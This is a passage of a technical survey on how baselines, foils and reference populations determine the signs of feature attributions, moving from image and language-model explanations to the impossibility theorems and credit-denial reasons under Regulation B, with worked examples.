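Contrastive attributions still depend on the baseline. If a method satisfies completeness, they sum to A's lead over B for the case minus A's lead over B for the baseline. If A leads B by 2 for the case and by 3 for the baseline, the sum is −1, even though the model chose A. In the three-option example, a feature set to 1 has four attributions, one for each combination of the two baselines and two foils.

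| Baseline value of the feature | A rather than B | A rather than C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |

Changing either the baseline or the foil reverses the sign, but changing both leaves it the same. Readers therefore can't interpret the sign unless the explanation specifies both.

### Foil classes in images

Image researchers noticed early that single-class maps may fail to separate the classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) used LRP on a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The maps for the two classes were almost the same and highlighted both animals, while the contrastive version highlighted only the animal whose class was being explained.

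Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply the idea to visual concepts instead of pixels. For each class, they extract ten recurring patterns from a late layer of an image classifier. They use Integrated Gradients, with a baseline in which every concept is absent, to divide the difference between the target's and the foil's logits among these concepts. A positive attribution means that the concept supports the target over the foil.

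One example contrasts beagles with English foxhounds, which the model often confuses. A concept extracted from pictures of beagles gets a strongly negative attribution, so its presence moves the model towards "foxhound". The baseline method scores how important a concept is for "beagle" and cannot give negative scores, so part of the improvement comes from allowing them.

They also split each attribution into its effect on the target's logit and its effect on the foil's. For beagle against foxhound, several concepts raise both logits and their effects largely cancel out, as expected for features that most hounds share. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the model confuses with beagles less often, more of the same concepts favour "beagle". The split is useful because a contrast of +1 could come from effects of +2 and +1 or from 0 and −1, which are different model behaviours.

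To test the attributions, they removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the logit difference in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The attributions' advantage over ordinary importance was clearest for concepts that support the foil. They advise caution about the exact sizes of the attributions because ten concepts reproduce the layer's activity only roughly, but the test supports the signs and the ranking.

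In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify the questions that saliency maps, which show each pixel's importance, could be used to answer. Questions differ in their reference frame ("Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?") and in how broad their categories are ("Why husky?" or "Why dog?"). A patch of fur may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat, so a map is easy to misread if the reader doesn't know which question it was meant to answer.

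They designed four measures for different kinds of question and tested five methods on each of four image models, using three collections of photographs. For a contrast between two classes, the measure removes the pixels that supposedly favour one class and tracks that class's probability relative to the other's. On one model and dataset, Iterated Integrated Attributions scored 25.2 and Integrated Gradients scored 13.7. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop, came first throughout the main results. On an older contrastive measure it came third for one of the models, so the ranking depends partly on the test.

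Their measures use differences between probabilities, which can move in the opposite direction from differences between logits. If the feature in the three-option example added 10 to C's logit instead of 3, it would still multiply the odds of A against B by 2.7. But C would have nearly all the probability, and the gap between A and B would shrink from 0.2 to almost 0.

### Foil words in language models

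A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explained these choices by comparing the chosen token with a foil. They gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The contrastive attribution highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

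Their contrastive scores subtract the foil's attribution from the target's. In the erasure-based version, a word gets a positive score if erasing it lowers the model's score for the target more than its score for the foil. They checked the contrastive scores against sentence pairs in which a grammatical rule determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For two language models, contrastive scores generally identified the decisive word better than ordinary ones, especially when it was far from the predicted word.

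They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. These gains are small, but the students called the contrastive scores useful in 65% of cases, compared with 47% for the ordinary ones.

Foils of the same kind tend to have similar attributions. When Yin and Neubig grouped possible foils for "he" by their attributions, female pronouns formed one group. Once an analyst has chosen a type of foil, such as pronouns of another gender, the specific word may therefore matter little. A follow-up, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), divides the logit difference between the chosen word and the foil among the input tokens by tracking how much each token contributes to it inside the model.

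In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use foil words to study language models' mistakes on standard tests. They find the first wrong token in an answer and a replacement that would have led to a correct answer, then use a form of LRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. A positive score means a prompt token supported the mistake, and a negative score means it supported the correction.

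In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The instruction about commas should have received a negative attribution, but it did not, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B its attribution was clearly negative. Across the failures on this instruction-following test, the total attribution to the instructions was non-negative in the smallest model and negative in both larger models. Some decrease in attribution was expected, because attributions roughly add up to the logit difference and the larger models more often preferred the correction. But the decrease could have come entirely from other parts of the prompt, so the change of sign for the instructions is informative.

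In a more direct check of the positive signs, masking the tokens with the highest attributions stopped the model from making its mistake in all 60 failures examined, and it took 1.7 tokens on average. But Tan and colleagues could find a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test, and many mathematical errors remained unexplained. Two annotators who read the same results agreed on the type of failure only 39% to 58% of the time before they settled on common definitions.

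### How much the foil changes in practice

Foils often make less difference than these examples suggest. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared ordinary and contrastive attributions for models that classify text. In two sentiment datasets that contrasted positive with negative, the two kinds of attribution had a correlation above 0.99. They suggest that with only two classes, an ordinary attribution already compares one with the other. For example, if one logit is always the negative of the other, subtracting one from the other doubles every attribution.

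With more classes, the agreement depended on the model. The table gives the range of rank correlations across three sizes of each model.

| Model | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

T5 produces its answer as text, so its task is more like the word choices that Yin and Neubig studied. Eberle and colleagues think contrastive explanations may be most useful for models that generate text. They also found that the two kinds of attribution differed more when the model was less certain. They note that their classes were few and often very different, such as dentists and psychologists, and that hundreds of closely related labels might give a different result.

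Tan and colleagues compared one foil with another. For 12 failures, they replaced the original foil with three alternatives. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the mistake stayed in the top ten. Plausible corrections of the same mistake are probably similar to one another, so this result is consistent with Yin and Neubig's groups of foils.

Signs could still change often, because these figures measure ranks or overlaps. Suppose three words have attributions of +3, +2 and +1 for the target and +1.5 each for the foil. The contrastive attributions are +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but the third word now counts against the target.

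### What replaces a missing word or component

Erasing a word raises the baseline problem again, because something has to take its place. Deleting the word moves everything after it and can leave an ungrammatical sentence. A program can instead insert a mask token, a vector of zeros, an average vector or a different word, and the sign may depend on the replacement. In a review that calls a meal "fine", "fine" would probably lower a model's rating compared with "excellent" and raise it compared with "awful".

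Some defaults are hard to put into words. For one of its methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses a baseline text in which every token has the ID 0. These IDs are only positions in a vocabulary list. In GPT-2's list, ID 0 is an exclamation mark, so applying the same rule to GPT-2 would compare a sentence with a row of exclamation marks. As with the all-zeros baseline for gender, the comparison depends on how someone happened to code the data.

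*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) removes the information in a word without choosing a single substitute. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its probability when the word at that position is unknown. A positive score means that knowing the word made the response more probable. The foil is every other response the model could have given.

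Researchers who study a model's internals face the same choice when they switch off a component, such as an attention head, which moves information between words. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several replacements for the component's output.

| Replacement | What stands in for the component's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros |
| Mean | Its average output over many prompts |
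| Resampled | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a deliberately altered prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that does least harm to the model's performance |

The rule for linear models applies here too. Suppose each unit of a head's output adds 1 to the logit of A relative to B, and the head's output is 1 on this prompt and 3 on average. Replacing the output with zero gives the head an attribution of +1, and replacing it with the mean gives −2. The first attribution measures the head's total contribution on this prompt, and the second measures how far that contribution is above or below its average.

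*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) explains why replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with its mean can give different results. If a head adds the same large constant on every prompt, it may look vital when its output is replaced with zeros, because later parts of the model rely on the constant. It may look irrelevant when the mean is used, because the mean preserves the constant. In the paper's small model, replacing the outputs of the first layer's heads with their means raised the error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

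In other studies, the choice of replacement value made little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off five heads of an 8-billion-parameter model reduced its performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means. *Successor Heads* (2023) likewise reports that resampling instead of averaging had little effect on its results. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), however, found that means often failed to distinguish groups of heads, so it uses zeros as a deliberately harsh test of whether the model needs a group. These studies compare average effects on performance, which can agree even when the signs for individual prompts differ.

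A coding mistake can matter more than the choice of replacement. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a natural way to program the removal of one head, which sets part of the attention layer's final output to zero. The model has already mixed the heads together by then, so this removes a bit of each. The measured effects had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from the correct procedure, and the two procedures' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The faulty version never isolates the head, so its results can't be read as the answer to a different question about that head.

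The replacement and the choice of output can also interact. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, disrupting the subject of a sentence with other words or random noise. It used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects concentrated on the subject's last token. With other words, the ratio was 4.33 when the output was a probability and 1.22 when it was a logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for the probability and 0.77 for the logit difference.

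## What the sign does not say about changing a feature

Once the user has fixed the baseline, the value function and the output, each attribution has a definite sign, which describes how the case already differs from the comparison. Many people who ask for an explanation also want to know what would happen if they changed something. The sign does not show this, though it is tempting to read a plus as meaning that more of the feature would help and a minus as meaning that less would.

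That reading fails even for the linear credit score. An applicant who earns $50,000 gets −4 for income because the baseline is $70,000, but every extra $10,000 would still add 2 points. A user who knows the baseline can recover the direction by dividing the attribution by the gap in income. Here, −4 divided by −2 (in units of $10,000) gives the coefficient, +2. If the model is curved, this division gives only the average slope between the baseline and the case, which may differ from the slope at the case.

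### A plus sign at the top of the curve

Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The background distribution is standard normal, so the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of (x − 1)² is then 2, which makes the average output 0. A person at x = 1 scores 2, so by completeness the feature gets an attribution of +2. The curve peaks at 1, so a move in either direction lowers the score, although this person might conclude from the plus sign and their above-average value that a higher value would raise it.

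| Value of x | Score | Attribution | Slope at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| −0.41 | 0 | 0 | +2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | +1.75 | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | +1.75 | −1 |

The people at 0.5 and 1.5 have the same score and the same attribution, but one should raise the feature and the other should lower it. The person at −0.41 gets an attribution of 0 although the score rises steeply there.

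Researchers have taken attributions near zero to mean "no effect." *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

### The impossibility theorems

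Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no rule for interpreting attributions can reliably tell whether the output rises or falls as a feature changes, even if the rule is more careful than reading off the sign. They set the problem up as a hypothesis test. The user picks a case, a feature and a range around the feature's current value, and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature moves through that range. The user can apply any rule to the attributions, including one that also uses the case and the baseline or makes random choices.

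Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its specificity is the probability that it answers "rising" when the output rises, and its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "falling" when the output falls. Both are worst-case figures, meaning the lowest probability over all the models that the user considers possible. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
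- The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in the specified way inside the range and follow straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.
- The baseline or background distribution reaches outside the range.

Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP meet the first two conditions. The theorem then states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions can already get specificity and sensitivity to sum to 1. Always answering "rising" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and tossing a coin gives ½ for each. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by "no better than random guessing". The phrase describes what a rule can guarantee across a whole class of models, so it does not imply that half of the answers will be wrong for the models people actually train.

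A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. Three models score applicants on income alone, and each model's score changes linearly between the incomes shown. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is $80,000.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $60,000 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| $80,000 (the baseline) | 8 | 8 | 12 |
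| Attribution of income | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Near the applicant, the score rises with income in model A and falls in model B, but income's attribution is +2 in both. A rule based only on the attribution therefore can't distinguish them. If it outputs "rising" with probability p, it is correct for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1. Models A and C are identical between $40,000 and $60,000, but their attributions for income have opposite signs.

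The general proof works in the same way. Completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's average output over the background distribution. One can give that average any value by changing the model's behaviour only outside the range. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the model can be a sum of such functions.

Observational Shapley values are not linear in this sense. In the credit card example, the score was a sum of two separate terms, but the observational attribution of cards also depended on income. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for observational values but leave the proof to future work.

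They also show that the sign can often be wrong for very simple models. One example is f = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, against a background in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, as it is for about 30% of the models, the attribution is negative although the output is rising. Always answering "falling" without looking at the attribution would be wrong about 31% of the time, so the sign adds almost nothing here.

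### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might behave better than the worst case. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess, E. coli proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random seeds and explained 20 test cases for each network.

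To find the true direction, they made 20 copies of a case, shifted one feature by up to 10% of its range either way, and compared the average outputs for upward and downward shifts. They predicted "rising" whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds. In a second task, they used the size of the attribution to guess whether shifting the feature changed the output by an unusually large amount.

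SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The direction task is harsher on SHAP than it needs to be, because the rule does not use the baseline. Suppose a linear model has a positive coefficient for a feature and the background is centred on the feature's average. The attribution is negative for everyone below average, so the rule would do little better than chance, even though a careful user could recover the direction by dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus its average. This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's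 minimum as the baseline than with its mean. Hardly any case lies below the minimum, so the attribution has the same sign as the average slope. The theorem avoids this problem because it allows rules that use the case and the baseline.

### What the theorems leave standing

For a linear model, division recovers the coefficient unless the case and the baseline have the same value for the feature. The attribution is then 0 and does not show the direction. If a lender guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, applicants know the direction without any attribution. For very small changes, the gradient at the case is enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on it always correctly determines whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the range is small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for such small changes because they depend on outputs far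 from the case.

Model A's +2 is also correct for the stated comparison, since the score is 2 points higher at $50,000 than at $80,000. If the model is a sum of separate functions, a feature's attribution is the amount the score would lose if that feature moved to the baseline's value. This no longer holds once features interact. For example, the investor whose shareholding got −1 would have made $1 less without the share. As Kumar and colleagues point out, swapping one input for the baseline's value is only one of the steps that a Shapley value averages, so choosing a desirable baseline does not turn the attributions into advice.

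Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation reveals about a model's behaviour on other inputs. They start with all the models in some class that give the explained input its observed output, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set of models is less complex than the starting set, measured by how well the models in each set can fit random labels.

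By this standard, interventional SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such trees can fit any sample of other cases and still produce the same attributions for this one. It is informative about trees with a fixed maximum depth, but the standard is easy to meet. The proof relies on being able to calculate the model's average output from the attributions and the score. Knowing that average rules out some trees, but an applicant can't use it to work out which way to change a feature.

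Günther and colleagues also show that gradients are not always informative about the effect of changing a feature. If someone adds tiny, steep ripples to a linear function, the gradient at the case reflects the ripple and is no guide to the effect of a pay rise of several thousand dollars. Gradients become informative if the model's steepness is limited and its slope cannot change too quickly. If the steepness is limited but the slope can change abruptly, they show that gradients are still informative when the explanation includes a guarantee that the gradient changes little within a stated distance of the case.

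### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a somewhat higher income would raise a score, a lender can enter a few higher incomes and compare the scores.

Questions about many features at once cost more. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark ten pixels in size. The auditor assumes that the output can't change faster than the inputs do, and looks for a change of more than 1% in the output when the pixels change by up to 5%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect such a reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, they give the probability of detection after n runs as

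1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the change in output to detect, δ is the size of the range and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies direct querying to refused credit. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to that feature that would get the applicant approved. In one example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

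They trained models on three credit datasets and listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores for each refused applicant. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

| Dataset | Refused applicants who could be approved by changing one feature | SHAP lists in which no feature would work alone |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 41.0% | 77.3% |
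| German Credit | 74.2% | 100.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 46.8% |

Some of these failures were unavoidable, because 59% of refused applicants on HELOC had no single change that would work. On German Credit, however, only about 26% were in that position, and SHAP failed everyone, partly because it often lists features that applicants can't change. When Cheon and colleagues excluded those features, the failure rate on German Credit fell to 65.1%. Such lists can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the most important feature in 68% of 77 public datasets.

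Even when changing a feature could get an applicant approved, naming the feature can mislead them if they don't know which direction to change it. With a more flexible model on Give Me Some Credit, 48.1% of SHAP lists included monthly income. One refused applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get approval by changing it, but only by reducing it by at least 581. Another was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they cut this to 66%, but not if they cut it to 55%. Such cases probably reveal a fault in the lender's model that a list of important features would not have shown.

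A responsiveness score depends on which changes count as possible, and it describes how the model responds to new entries in a form. Whether an applicant can get a guarantor, and what else would change in their finances if they did, depend on facts outside the model.

### Accepted neighbours as the background

Another approach keeps Shapley values but changes the comparison. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, propose Counterfactual SHAP, which uses a separate background for each refused applicant. In their tests, the background is the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. They measure similarity by adding the differences in percentile over all features. Watson similarly restricts the references to cases with the outcome the user wanted and lets the user hold some features fixed.

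Albini and colleagues explain a risk score, so a positive attribution counts towards rejection. In one figure they plot a refused applicant on two features, A and B, and calculate the attributions against several backgrounds. When the background is the whole training set, A has a negative attribution, which means it counts against rejection. When the background is similar people who were accepted, both features count towards rejection, A more than B.

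The two signs for Feature A are compatible, just as the same income can count in an applicant's favour when the baseline is poorer and against them when it is richer. A refused applicant will usually find the comparison with accepted neighbours more useful, because those people are in a similar position and got the loan. The attributions then divide the gap between the applicant's risk and the neighbours' average risk. If the neighbours are close to the acceptance threshold, that gap is roughly how far the applicant was from being accepted.

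The new background still doesn't tell the applicant which way to move. In another figure, two refused applicants have similar attributions, with Feature A the most important for both. One needs to raise A and the other needs to lower it. Albini and colleagues therefore report a direction separately, which can be shown as an arrow beside each attribution:

direction for feature i = sign of (average of feature i among the accepted neighbours − xi)

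The arrow points up if the neighbours have more of the feature on average and down if they have less. It depends only on where the neighbours are, so moving that way is not guaranteed to change the decision. If half the accepted neighbours have a value of 2 and half have 10, an applicant at 5 gets an arrow pointing up, towards the average of 6, although the nearest accepted value is 2.

To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated users who change only the few features that count most against them, in the direction of the arrows and in random proportions. They measured a user's effort as the total shift in percentiles needed to reverse the decision. They trained tree-based models on HELOC, on loans from Lending Club and on ratings of wine quality, and explained up to 4,000 rejected cases from each dataset.

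The table compares Counterfactual SHAP with its strongest competitor, ordinary SHAP with a background of everyone the model accepts. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a reversal with smaller changes to the features, minus the percentage in which the changes were larger.

| Features the user may change | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
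| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

Counterfactual SHAP did better when users could change several features, but slightly worse on two of the datasets when they could change only one. Ordinary SHAP does not show which way to change a feature, so Albini and colleagues gave it one fixed direction per feature, based on correlations in the whole training set. Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may therefore come from having directions for each individual rather than from its background. Albini and colleagues also assumed how users would react instead of observing real applicants.

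The results depended heavily on the number of neighbours in the background. With a single accepted neighbour and five changeable features, the figure for HELOC fell from +6.4 to −31.7. With 1,000 neighbours, the figure for wine quality fell from +9.7 to −37.0. The best number was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset.

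## Explaining credit denials: which applicants to compare with

Lenders in the United States already have to choose a comparison when they explain a credit denial. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give rejected applicants either the specific reasons or notice of their right to request them. A lender that relies on a credit score therefore needs a rule for choosing a few reasons from all the factors in the score.

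### Two comparisons in the official guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the regulation, in *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to pick the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Or it can make the same comparison with the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either one.

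The approach goes back to a 1982 interpretation by the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time. Congress later gave that job to the CFPB, whose *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reissued the regulation without adding substantive obligations. Further amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* and the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* list the same three major changes, which concern neutral policies that harm protected groups, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of them concerns the choice of reasons, and the CFPB's website still included both comparisons in August 2026.

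Lenders have a strong incentive to use one of the two comparisons, because the CFPB notes that good-faith compliance with the interpretation protects them from civil liability. An applicant would therefore find it hard to object that the lender should have used the other.

For a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor, both methods are attributions under another name. If gi(xi) is the number of points for factor i, the applicant's shortfall on that factor is

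shortfall on factor i = average of gi(ri) over the references r − gi(xi)

This is the factor's interventional Shapley value, computed against those references, with the sign reversed, so a positive number means the factor counts against the applicant. Suppose the passing score is 150 and an applicant scores 140.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who narrowly passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who narrowly passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
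|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 62 | 65 | +12 | +15 |
| Credit use | 45 | 38 | 65 | −7 | +20 |
| Age of credit file | 45 | 52 | 50 | +7 | +5 |
| Total | 140 | 152 | 180 | +12 | +40 |

The guidance permits comparing the refused applicant either with all applicants or with those who narrowly passed. Credit use is the leading reason for the refusal in the first comparison, but in the second it counts in the applicant's favour and so could not appear among the reasons.

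Comparing a refused applicant with people who narrowly passed has the advantage of always identifying at least one factor that counts against the applicant. Those people all scored higher, so the applicant's shortfalls must have a positive sum. The comparison with all applicants offers no such guarantee. If a lender refuses most people, a refused applicant can score above the overall average. The applicant can even be above average on every factor, in which case the calculation produces no reason for the refusal.

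### What the notice can leave out

A lender must disclose the principal reasons for a denial. The CFPB sets no fixed number but considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored. The lender must include a principal factor even if it would puzzle the applicant, as "age of automobile" might.

However, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. The notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The signs help determine which factors appear in the notice, but the applicant may see neither the signs nor the comparison behind them. If the applicant in the table applied to two lenders with the same scorecard and the same pool of applicants, one notice could begin with "payment history" and the other with "credit use". The applicant would probably conclude that the lenders had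 judged the application differently.

### The Wells Fargo proposal

Subtracting average points works only if each factor has points of its own. If heavy credit use is more damaging after a missed payment, credit use has no separate score to compare with an average. Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo address this problem in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They propose Baseline Shapley, the attribution against a single baseline, with a reference point that the lender would approve. The method divides the difference in log odds of default between the refused applicant and this reference among the factors, and a positive attribution again counts against the applicant.

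Nair and colleagues discuss several possible reference points. They report that a common practice is to use very favourable values of every factor, at or close to the maximum, and suggest that the median or some other percentile would be more reasonable. For the applicant, the best reference may be the nearest point at which the lender would approve the application, since it shows the smallest changes that would have been enough. But this point differs for every applicant, which makes it harder to explain to many customers, and its position depends on an estimated model. If some factors are easier to change than others, the lender can look for the nearest approved point that differs only on those. Nair and colleagues do not choose among these options, and remark that "any reference point will work for our methodology".

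The choice of reference affects what the result explains. One illustration of the method uses 50,000 simulated credit card customers, each with ten credit-related factors, and a neural network trained to predict default. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. The reference takes the 75th percentile of each factor, after the scale for credit age is reversed, and its predicted probability of default is only 1.6%.

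One refused applicant has a predicted probability of 29.4%. The gap in log odds between this applicant and the reference is 3.24, of which credit age accounts for 1.93 and recent credit inquiries for 1.01. But the threshold of 25% is only 0.22 below the applicant on the same scale. About 93% of the gap lies between the reference and the threshold, where the lender would have approved the application. The attributions therefore explain why this applicant is riskier than a very safe customer, not why the applicant just missed approval. Using references at or slightly above the passing score, as in the CFPB's guidance, would focus the explanation on why the applicant was refused.

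The reference also has no late payments and no recent inquiries. Nair and colleagues constrained the model so that more of either can never lower the predicted risk, and they recommend such constraints for credit models in general. With this reference, late payments and inquiries can therefore count against an applicant or get zero, but never count in the applicant's favour. A second refused applicant has no inquiries and gets 0 for them. If the comparison were with people who narrowly passed, some of whom probably have several inquiries, having none might well count in this applicant's favour.

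Attributions also depend on how the lender groups the factors. The second applicant has a predicted probability of 85.8% and a poor payment record, which is described by three overlapping factors. Separately, these factors get 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, so credit age, with 1.57, ranks third. When Nair and colleagues combine the three into one factor, late payments, it gets 4.48 and credit age ranks second, far behind. The applicant's two measures of debt get +0.03 and −0.20 separately but −0.33 together, so the attribution of a group is not simply the sum of the separate attributions.

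### Two samples of near-passing applicants

In October 2026, Agus Sudjianto, one of the paper's six authors, revisited the choice of references with Burakov. They kept the method and the passing band fixed and changed only which members of the band served as references.

They simulated credit records in which three hidden traits, including financial stress, produce correlated values on six groups of characteristics: revolving credit (mainly credit cards), delinquency, file age, credit seeking, instalment debt and public records such as bankruptcies. They trained a model made of many decision trees on 100,000 records and set the cutoff so that it refused the riskiest 20%. For references, they used records from a separate sample that passed with a predicted risk no more than 0.3 log-odds units below the cutoff. Each run had between 2,199 and 2,564 such records. They repeated the whole simulation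 five times and explained 400 refusals each time.

Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant with two sets of 50 references. For the broad sample, they drew 50 records at random from the band. For the similar sample, they took the 50 that the model's trees most often sorted into the same final group as the applicant. They replaced characteristics in whole groups, because a credit card's limit, balance and rate of use must be consistent with each other. With six groups, each reference needed 64 runs of the model, few enough to calculate the attributions exactly.

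Switching from the broad to the similar sample changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. In 11% of cases it changed from delinquency to revolving credit, and in 5% it changed the other way. Averaged over all applicants, delinquency's attribution fell only from 0.85 to 0.74 and revolving credit's rose only from 0.42 to 0.46, so a lender that monitored just these averages could miss how many individual notices would change.

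With the same references, replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7% of applicants, and retraining the model with other software changed it for 3% to 6%. Switching between the two sets of references changed the leading reason more than four times as often as correcting the model's errors did, although both sets consisted of people who had narrowly passed.

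### One applicant, two leading reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov describe a refused applicant who has one account at least 90 days past due and uses 53% of a $30,809 revolving credit limit.

| | Applicant | Broad sample, average | Similar sample, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Credit limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
| Amount owed on revolving credit | $16,229 | $8,176 | $8,089 |
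| Accounts 30 or more days past due | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Accounts 90 or more days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account, months | 294 | 81 | 181 |

The attributions follow, in log odds of default. A plus again means that the characteristic counted against the applicant.

| | Broad sample | Similar sample |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
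| File age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The sign for revolving credit changes because the two reference samples use different shares of their credit limits. References in the broad sample use 53% on average, the same as the applicant, so the attribution is close to zero. Its small negative value may reflect the applicant's higher limit, which lowers risk in this simulation. References in the similar sample use only 27%, so the applicant's credit use is a large disadvantage compared with theirs.

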